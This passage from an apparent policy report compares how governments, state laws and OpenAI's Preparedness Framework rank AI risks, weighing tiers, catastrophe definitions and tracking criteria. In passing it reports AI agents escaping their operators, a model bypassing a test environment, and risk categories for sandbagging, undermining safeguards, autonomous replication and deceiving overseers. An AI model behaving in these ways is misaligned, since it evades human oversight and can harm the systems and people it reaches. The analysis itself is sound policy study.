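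Critics want loss of control over AI to have its own entry. Responding to a parliamentary question about this from February 2026, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the government already treats AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps an AI risk register that covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios. This fairly answers the charge that nobody in government is considering the danger, but it doesn't explain how ministers compare the danger with a pandemic or a power cut. A score would help them make that comparison.

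The government's own definitions support the critics on one point, because although AI as a whole may be a chronic risk, a system that escaped its operators and attacked a hospital network would be a sudden event needing an emergency response. Smaller incidents of this kind have already happened. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that escaped OpenAI agents had intruded on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed a British test environment in August.

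Officials can also score unfamiliar risks. They gave a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, "disease X", a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. But they could draw on the record of earlier pandemics, and there is no such record for a severe loss of control over AI. Expert estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe would cover every band on the scale. Experts might disagree less about a narrower scenario with a five-year limit, and even a provisional score would show what officials had assumed. Adding one well-defined scenario therefore seems reasonable, but the case for scoring AI as a whole is weak, because a single number would have to cover harms as different as a cyberattack and a slow loss of jobs.

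### The US instruction to NIST

The US plan assigns tasks to named agencies, but its passage on free speech and American values does not rank risks. In that passage, the White House tells the Commerce Department, through NIST, to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion ...", but sets no deadline. The stated reasons are that government policy should not interfere with free expression and that the AI federal agencies buy should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

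This change ranks risks by scope, since an organisation using the revised framework would not be prompted to consider these subjects. In this passage, the White House objects to the political effect of official guidance on misinformation, and does not argue that misinformation is rare or mild. A supporter could reasonably believe that such guidance leads companies to suppress lawful speech, and that this does more harm than the misinformation would. Comparing these risks would require some estimate of each harm, which the passage does not give.

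The deletion's effect will depend on how NIST interprets the instruction. "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" does not have to cover a hiring system that rejects qualified women, which most people would call discrimination or harmful bias. The instruction names only the general framework, not the separate *Generative AI Profile*, which covers harmful bias and environmental damage. Companies can still work on subjects that NIST no longer mentions.

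The plan still addresses some false content. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the White House describes malicious deepfakes as a growing threat to individuals, institutions and the justice system, and warns that fabricated evidence could obstruct trials. The plan therefore treats forged evidence as a risk, while NIST has to stop referring to misinformation in general. This may be because forged evidence is easier for officials to act on. Courts already have rules of evidence, and excluding a forgery raises fewer free-speech problems than policing what chatbots tell the public.

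The White House also treats regulation itself as a risk. In its AI action plan, it warned that federal funding would go elsewhere if states had burdensome AI rules, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). The Bulletin objected that the United States had little red tape to remove compared with Europe, or even with China in some areas.

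By September 2026 the American debate had turned to what models are able to do, whereas the instruction to NIST had concerned the content of their output. OhmyNews described members of Congress discussing audits of developers, emergency shutdown switches and a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### China's grading system

TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, released in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes examples including the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity and water supplies,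 and emotional dependence on humanlike AI products. TC260 also warned that it could not rule out a sudden leap in intelligence after which AI would compete with humanity for control.

TC260 sorts the risks by cause into three unranked classes: those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use, and derivative effects on society and the environment.

The framework has a five-level grading system, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, the grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A diagnostic tool in every hospital would presumably get a higher grade than a booking assistant in one restaurant. The grades show which systems need stricter safeguards, but not whether a ministry should put more effort into job losses or weapons. The three factors describe the system and its use rather than any harm, so they are at best a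 rough guide to expected harm. In the official announcement, which Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator spoke only of "exploring" methods of grading.

A later draft standard is closer to a conventional risk assessment. According to China Briefing, it grades AI applications by the probability and severity of their risks, again on five levels, and the strictest applicable level becomes the overall grade. The draft lists risks in five domains, including information, the physical world and ethics.

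Like the UK's method of scoring impact by the most severe consequences, the Chinese rule prevents an average from hiding a serious danger. A hypothetical application graded 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 in the five domains would average 1.6, but the rule gives it a 4. An application graded 4 in every domain would get the same grade. The rule also pushes grades upwards. If each domain had an independent 20% chance of a 4, about 67% of applications would get at least one. Regulators trying to focus on the worst systems might then find most applications in the same high class.

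Sheehan and Singer's best evidence of how the Communist Party prioritises among the risks in the framework comes from the binding rules. The main reason for those rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on employment as secondary concerns. Standards followed a similar order. TC260 mapped out the standards needed for the first framework four months after publishing it, and those in effect by October 2025 included standards on labelling AI-generated content.

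The proposed countermeasures also vary in how specific they are. For weapons, TC260 recommends excluding sensitive data from training, and for loss of control it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. For the spread of defects through open-source models, it recommends little more than stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

TC260 has since published a third version, which Xinhua reported on 14 September 2026 in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) retains the three classes and an appendix on grading, and adds a longer appendix on managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. TC260 gives development and safety equal weight in principle, but in the framework's clearest statement of priority, it calls promoting AI innovation the foremost task. A year earlier, Sheehan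 and Singer had judged that China gave development opportunities more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

The new framework also includes risks that a purely technical list would omit. OhmyNews points to cognitive warfare, threats to state ideology, and supply disruptions caused by foreign export controls. TC260 lists the last of these as a safety risk inherent in AI. A foreign export ban could harm a Chinese developer, but it is more a risk to China's objectives than a danger posed by AI. Including it makes sense under ISO's definition of risk, which depends on the assessor's objectives.

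The position of a risk in these lists is weak evidence of its priority. Human control comes first in version 2.0's appendix on trustworthy AI, but preventing loss of control comes last among the five governing principles of version 3.0. The wording is more informative. The Straits Times compared the first two versions and found that the loss-of-control scenario was described more sharply in the second, which also made prevention a governing principle. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese officials evidently take the danger more seriously than they did in 2024, but the change in wording doesn't show how likely they think it is or what share of a budget it receives.

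Chinese officials also differ in which risks they emphasise. HK01, in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, reported a numbered list of six AI risks by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security: threats to political security, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. The list did not include loss of human control. Chen's article appeared within days of TC260's new framework. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the security minister and the standards committee each emphasise the risks they are responsible for.

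In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". If he is right, the two countries would find it easier to agree on a list of risks than on how to rank them.

### Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets priorities by where people use AI. OhmyNews reports that it focuses on ten high-impact areas, among them energy, health care, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education. A hiring tool therefore gets higher priority than a video game, without anyone having to estimate the harm from either. This approach is simple to administer because officials can usually identify a system's purpose more easily than its danger.

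The method works less well for systems with no fixed use. The same AI agent could arrange a loan and book a medical appointment, and OhmyNews argues that a law organised by area cannot properly regulate systems that move between areas. The government has received only about a dozen requests to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, so few companies seem to have tested where the limits of that category lie. The science ministry aims to finish revising its guidelines on high-impact AI by January 2027, one of the few actions in any of these countries with both a responsible body and a target date.

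In Taiwan, individual ministries rank AI risks. The Ministry of Digital Affairs supplies a table of risk types, a checklist and a procedure for identifying, assessing and responding to risks. Each ministry that regulates a sector must follow the procedure when it writes its own rules. NIST's guides work in a similar way but are voluntary.

A health ministry probably knows more about faulty diagnoses than a central AI office would. But the health and finance ministries could each rank the risks in their own sectors well without settling whether the next ten inspectors should go to hospitals or banks. Someone has to make that comparison when setting the national budget, and the sector rankings will help only if the ministries have measured harm in similar terms.

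## Laws that sort risks by tier or threshold

The European Union and three American states have laws that treat some AI risks more strictly than others. The EU sorts mainly by what people use a system for, and the states by how large and how sudden the harm would be. Laws can't leave the order of risks as vague as a national strategy can, because a company has to know which duties apply to it and from what date.

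### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have been starting in stages since then, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. The Act has four tiers, which AgentWiki's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification* labels prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. A company can place its system by asking four questions in order:

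1. Does the Act ban the practice? One example is social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment of people. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025.
2. Is the system high-risk? It is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product-safety laws and needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which lists uses in education, hiring, credit and policing, among others. The provider must then manage the system's risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.
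3. Does the company owe people information? The operator of a chatbot, for example, has to make clear that users are talking to a machine. This duty can apply to high-risk systems as well.
4. Does anything remain? A spam filter, for example, normally falls outside the first three tiers, and the Act places no mandatory requirements on it.

A system's classification depends heavily on its "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) treat as a general principle. The Commission's online guide defines the term as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions described in the provider's own documents. Under the text of the law reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system with a listed purpose is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance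 because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document why it thinks the system poses no such risk.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because they have no single purpose. All providers of these models must document them. Providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which in EU law are large-scale risks specific to those models. By default, a model belongs to this group if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The regulator can also consider other measures, such as the number of users, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models below the threshold.

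### Legal categories and expected harm

Nobody has to estimate a system's expected harm to find its tier, so a more harmful system can face lighter rules. Suppose a hiring tool screens 200 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, or two people. Suppose also that a companion chatbot has ten million users and pushes one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, into a serious mental-health crisis. The hiring tool is high-risk. If the chatbot's maker intends it only as entertainment, and it uses no banned technique, the maker may owe users little more than a notice that they are talking to a machine.

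As with South Korea's high-impact areas, the best defence of the EU's tiers is that a system's purpose is easier to identify than its danger. This matters because companies need to know their duties before anyone has been hurt. California's legislators recognised the same need in their AI law, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They told the state officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law covers them, how complex that judgement would be, and whether outsiders could verify it. The EU's tiers do fairly well on the first two tests but worse on the third, because the provider describes the system's purpose. Sorting systems by expected harm would do badly on all three.

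Another defence is that some of the tiers protect rights. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnicity, she has grounds for complaint even if the bank's system treats everyone else well, but a measure of total harm across the population would give her case almost no weight. This is a good reason to give her legal protection, but it is less help to a regulator deciding how 20 inspectors should divide their time among thousands of high-risk systems, since the Act does not rank the uses within that tier. An exam-marking tool and a tool for assessing asylum claims, for example, face broadly the same duties.

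The Act takes some account of expected harm. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, much as NIST does. It also lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if the use falls within an area already listed and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already there. The Commission must therefore compare risks, but only when considering additions, and this power does not cover uses in areas that the legislators never listed, however dangerous those uses become.

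Sorting by model size has the opposite weakness. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objected that the bill would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

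Newsom's complaint is close to an argument for the EU's tiers, although the EU also uses a size threshold. Using both seems better than using either alone. The rules on use cover a small model that rejects job applicants, and the rules on systemic risk cover a very large model even before anyone has decided what to use it for.

### Four risks that providers must always assess

The Act leaves much of the detail on systemic risk to a Code of Practice, whose final text the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they described the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

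CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a provider first identifies the systemic risks of its model, then estimates how likely and severe each one is and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable. Each risk has its own threshold, so a provider cannot offset a bad result on cyberattacks with a good one on biological weapons. The procedure has no rule for which of two unacceptable risks to work on first.

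The ranking comes in at the first step. Providers must always assess four risks:

- CBRN weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Providers have to identify any other systemic risks themselves. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, they compile a list from broad types of risk in an appendix: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. Providers must develop scenarios of how each systemic risk they identify could happen.

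For example, a provider must consider discrimination, because fundamental rights are on the list of types, but it can stop there if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. For cyber offence, it must carry out the later steps even if it expects to find nothing. The provider therefore decides whether discrimination gets a full assessment, and it has an obvious interest in avoiding one.

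The drafters gave discrimination lower priority as they revised the code. The first draft, in late 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyber offence and loss of control. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risk. It placed discrimination among additional risks for providers to consider, separate from the ones they had to assess. Critics objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The final text partly meets that objection by requiring providers to consider fundamental rights when they compile their lists of risks, but it does not restore discrimination to the risks they must always assess.

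There is a respectable legal argument for the drafters' choice. Systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, but even a crude program from ten years ago could discriminate against job applicants. The Act also covers discrimination in its high-risk tier, where a regulator can examine a hiring tool as it is used on real applicants. The argument is less persuasive for a bias that one model passes on to thousands of products, because the model's provider is best placed to find it. The argument also depends on the high-risk duties being in force.

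The four compulsory assessments may also be less work than they seem. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI, Safety and Security* (2025) will often require signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, but not where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A provider with a plainly harmless model could therefore rule out a risk quickly. Adding discrimination as a fifth compulsory risk would then have added little work where a model posed no such risk, though conclusively ruling out bias is probably harder than showing that a weak model cannot design a weapon.

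### Ranking by timetable

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new timetable is as follows.

| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
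| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

*Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives the dates for general-purpose models, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives those for the new bans and the postponed duties. Together the dates amount to an order of priority. A developer of a very large model has to answer for the risk of cyberattacks about 16 months before the maker of a hiring tool has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The delay also weakens the argument for leaving discrimination to the high-risk tier, since that tier's duties don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

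The legislators may not have intended this order. High-risk duties depend on technical standards and, for some products, on outside assessors. A ban on generating child sexual abuse material needs neither. Rules that are easy to write will tend to start first, whatever the size of the harm. The Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties by 16 months, but it also helps companies that want to find discrimination in their systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it gives companies a wider legal basis under data-protection law for processing data to detect bias.

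Delay does the most predictable harm when a rule addresses something already happening. If the high-risk duties would prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals of jobs and loans a month (an invented figure), postponing them by 16 months would allow 16,000 more. Postponing a rule against a rare catastrophe would usually do no harm, but could do a great deal if the catastrophe happened during the delay. The expected harm from postponing that rule could still be greater, so the timetable isn't obviously wrong, but the dates alone aren't evidence that anyone made this comparison.

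Orrick adds that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models. The effect will depend partly on the Office's staff.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and report on each new model. Legislators left out other AI risks. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts this focus with concerns such as misinformation and privacy.

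For a risk to be catastrophic under SB 53, it must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's model must materially contribute to the harm. Three further conditions apply:

- The harm is large: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion.
- It arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

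The law excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Two hypothetical cases with the same total loss show how much the single-incident condition matters. In one, a model acting without human oversight steals $1.2 billion from a bank in a night. In the other, the same model, also unsupervised, tricks 1.2 million people out of $1,000 each over a year.

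| | Theft from the bank | Thefts from individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| More than $1 billion in property? | Yes | Yes |
| Listed cause? | Yes, theft without human oversight | Yes, theft by false pretence |
| Single incident? | Yes | Probably not |
| Catastrophic risk? | Yes | Probably not |

It would be difficult to argue that the year of fraud was one continuous incident, even though the law does not define the word "incident" on its own. An earlier version of the bill referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A year-long fraud could well be a scheme, but legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law is therefore less likely to cover gradual harm, although it sets a lower threshold for the number of people harmed than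 the earlier version, which required more than 100.

The list of causes also excludes some sudden disasters. If a model supervised by doctors miscalculated drug doses and 60 hospital patients died in one night, none of the listed causes would fit. Apparently, none would fit either if criminals directed a model step by step through a cyberattack that cut off power and 60 people died, because the clause on cyberattacks requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. Help with a biological weapon, by contrast, counts even when a person is in charge throughout. The EU's Code covers cyber offence with or without human oversight, and it includes manipulation, which California's list omits.

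Probability plays little part in the definition. It excludes a risk that will almost certainly kill 40 people a year, but covers a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 60 people in a single incident (an expected 0.06 deaths) if a court considers that chance material.

The expert group that Newsom set up after his veto had advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. To justify the choice of causes, the legislative committee argued that each one involves a capability that once required expert-level knowledge. This argument explains why weapons and cyberattacks were included better than it explains why other risks were left out. A model that can hold millions of persuasive conversations at once also poses a danger that a search engine does not, and the committee described that danger at some length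 in the same analysis. The committee also acknowledged that bias, privacy violations and the displacement of workers had already had real effects, while loss of control was still a subject of scientific debate.

A stronger argument for the single-incident condition is that slow harms can be stopped partway through. The police can interrupt a year-long fraud, but nobody can intervene halfway through a disaster that takes one night, so precautions against the disaster are worth more. The British government gives a similar reason for keeping chronic risks out of its emergency register. The argument fails if nobody notices the slow harm, and people who have each lost $1,000 may never learn that the same model deceived them all.

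SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risks, and it doesn't set an amount they must spend. Amendments cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a thousandth of the property damage that makes a risk catastrophic under the law. A hiring tool in the EU's high-risk tier will eventually face more detailed duties than California places on a model that might help to build a weapon. A risk's position in one of these laws therefore shows how it compares with other risks in the same law, but gives little indication of whether one legislature takes it more seriously than another.

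### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, the same single-incident condition and the same list of causes. The laws differ in what they require developers and officials to do about it.

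| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | March 2026 (final text) | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Official review of the law | Yearly, on which models and developers it covers | Yearly from 2028, on any part | Yearly from 2029, on any part |

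The agreement of three states is weak evidence that the definition is right. New York's legislators first passed a different one, covering harm to 100 or more people. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and the compromise adopted much of California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three laws as using one core template. A common template spares developers from preparing three sets of documents, but any risk that California's legislators overlooked is now missing from all three laws.

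The definition also limits most of the other duties. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has met requirements that mostly concern catastrophic risk, so the audits will add scrutiny of weapons and loss of control but not of slow fraud. The reporting rules are narrower still. In all three states, developers must report an incident as a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 intrusion on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents would not have met that test unless somebody had been hurt, although a developer might have to report such an event under a separate heading for models that deceive their developers.

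California's yearly review will not correct omissions of this kind. The state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it is not required to consider the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their state's law, so they could propose lengthening the list of causes or restoring the words "course of conduct". New York's first report is due from January 2028.

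## How AI developers choose which risks their frameworks cover

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published one almost two years before the law passed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which severe risks the company tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. It is a useful case because OpenAI has changed the list of risks once and published criteria for choosing them when it did.

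OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing its criteria, and says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One developer's judgement about which risks matter can therefore shape another's framework, much as New York and Illinois used California's definition of a catastrophe in their laws.

### From four categories to three

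OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

OpenAI (2023) wrote that it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It had no formal test for adding a risk to its list. It also grouped risks for convenience, to keep the list compact and let specialists build tests for one area at a time. It called its thresholds speculative, said the list was almost certainly incomplete, and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

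In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of risk and puts five more in a new class called Research Categories.

| Category in 2023 | Where it went in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| CBRN weapons | Biological and chemical: Tracked. Nuclear and radiological: Research |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement: Tracked. Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation: Research |
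| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| No category of its own | Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards: Research |

OpenAI's obligations depend heavily on whether a risk is in a Tracked Category or a Research Category. OpenAI measures capability in the Tracked Categories at every release the framework covers, and each category has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger without ready precedent, so it needs safeguards even during development. For the Research Categories, OpenAI mainly promises to study how the harm could happen, work on better tests and share summaries where feasible.

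OpenAI's framework implicitly ranks risks in three grades, with Tracked Categories first, Research Categories second and risks outside both last. OpenAI does not order the three Tracked Categories, but it prioritises tests of biological capabilities over tests of chemical ones, and research on nuclear risks over research on radiological ones, because the potential harm is more severe.

The safeguards also differ between Tracked Categories. At High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model, misuse by customers, and the model acting wrongly in large-scale internal use. For biology and chemistry it requires the first two, and for self-improvement only protection against theft. Each safeguard addresses a particular route to harm, so these differences don't rank the categories by danger. For example, a model that speeds up the work of OpenAI's own engineers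 doesn't need the same controls on customers as one that could help a terrorist.

OpenAI also demoted the risk from models that can survive on their own. Its 2023 framework rated a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction as critical risk, and required OpenAI to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered its score. In the 2025 framework, the listed response to such a model is to make autonomous replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI says its account of how this capability would cause harm was not mature enough for tracking. That is a better reason to do more research than to give up a stopping rule the company already had.

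OpenAI also changed some thresholds between the 2023 and 2025 versions of its framework. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity was to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, this became the ability to do so in many well-defended critical systems, which is easier to reach. The biological threshold became harder to reach. In 2023, a model was at the critical level if it enabled anyone to make a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The 2025 version dropped that condition and limited the critical level to models that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

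### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
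4. Net new: people could not already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators, using tools that existed without advanced AI, for example in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately once it happens, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A risk that fails any one criterion is excluded, however strongly it meets the others. Probability hardly matters, since a path to harm can be plausible and still very unlikely. Severity matters only as a minimum threshold, which separates a disaster that kills 5,000 people from one that kills 50 but does not rank one that kills five million above one that kills 5,000. The threshold therefore cannot by itself ensure that the most severe risks receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude", which is OpenAI's stated reason for setting the bar high.

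The criteria in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) make more sense as a rough measure of how much early preparation would help than as a measure of expected harm. The company says it prioritises advance preparation for capabilities that meet them. If a harm is instantaneous, waiting for evidence of it risks serious damage. If OpenAI can measure the capability, testing before release can give a warning. If the harm is net new, existing defences were probably not built for it.

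With its criteria, OpenAI estimates the marginal benefit only of testing a model and adding safeguards before release. Reducing a risk that fails the criteria could still be an excellent use of a company's money if something else would work, such as monitoring how people use the product. The criteria are therefore a reasonable way to decide what belongs in a testing programme, but they can't justify giving a risk less effort overall.

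### Persuasion, biological weapons and job loss

OpenAI publishes its conclusions about which risks to track, with short explanations, but does not score each risk on each criterion. The table applies OpenAI's definitions to three risks, and several of the entries are debatable.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Help with a biological weapon | Gradual job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
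| Measurable | Partly | Yes, by indirect tests | Partly |
| Severe | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| Net new | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | In some cases | Yes | No |
| Likely result | Not tracked | Tracked | Not tracked |

Help with making a biological weapon is the risk that most easily meets the criteria for inclusion. A novice who could not make a pathogen with a search engine might manage it with a capable model, and OpenAI writes that a new agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions while society has few safeguards against it. The company tests whether models can supply sensitive information for each of five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and whether they can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. These tests are indirect, because a model can answer every question about laboratory work correctly without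 its user being able to follow the advice. OpenAI therefore lists laboratory studies among the more expensive checks it may add.

Gradual job loss probably passes the severity test. If five million people each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total would be $250 billion a year, though employers might save much of that money, and OpenAI does not say whether it counts gross or net damage. The risk is harder to measure, because OpenAI can test whether a model does an accountant's tasks, but not how many accountants will be dismissed or how quickly they will find other work. A cyberattack that destroyed $250 billion in one night would meet the last criterion, but gradual job loss fails it because the losses build up over years and governments have remedies such as retraining and unemployment benefits, even if they use them badly.

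Persuasion is the difficult case. The path to harm is clear enough, since a campaign could use a model to hold millions of individual conversations before an election. This risk is probably net new, because OpenAI's definition takes cost into account and no campaign could previously afford so many skilled canvassers. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, but it is harder to measure whether such conversations change how a country votes. The main difficulty is severity, because a manipulated election, though a serious harm, kills nobody directly and has no obvious dollar value. It counts as severe only if one includes what the winner does afterwards, such as starting a war. The result also arrives in a single night and may be impossible to undo until the next election, so it is hard to say whether the last criterion rules persuasion out.

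A harm to democracy can fail to meet OpenAI's criteria because the company measures severity in casualties and money. The criteria reflect a judgement about which kinds of harm count, made before anyone estimates how large those harms are.

### Where persuasion went

In 2023 OpenAI had defined the levels of persuasion by comparing a model's output with human work:

- Low: a poor-quality article.
- Medium: typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper.
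- High: a "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically.
- Critical: content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI considered a model at the high level unfit for release unless safeguards lowered its score. It thought persuasion at the critical level would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

Since April 2025 OpenAI has handled persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, as neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. OpenAI's reasons are that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm. OpenAI says its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political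 campaigning and lobbying, investigates customers who run influence operations, and has supported state legislation on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework put tests of deception and social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving up access or information, under persuasion. OpenAI now treats a model's deception of its overseers as a way of undermining safeguards, and social engineering as part of long-range autonomy. The framework no longer has a threshold for a model that is simply very good at changing people's minds.

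Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that no such response could cope with a model at the old critical level, and that a company should track a danger long before it becomes a problem. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's models, whose answer was that the company's reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should be at least a Research Category. That recommendation is sensible, although a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence for it.

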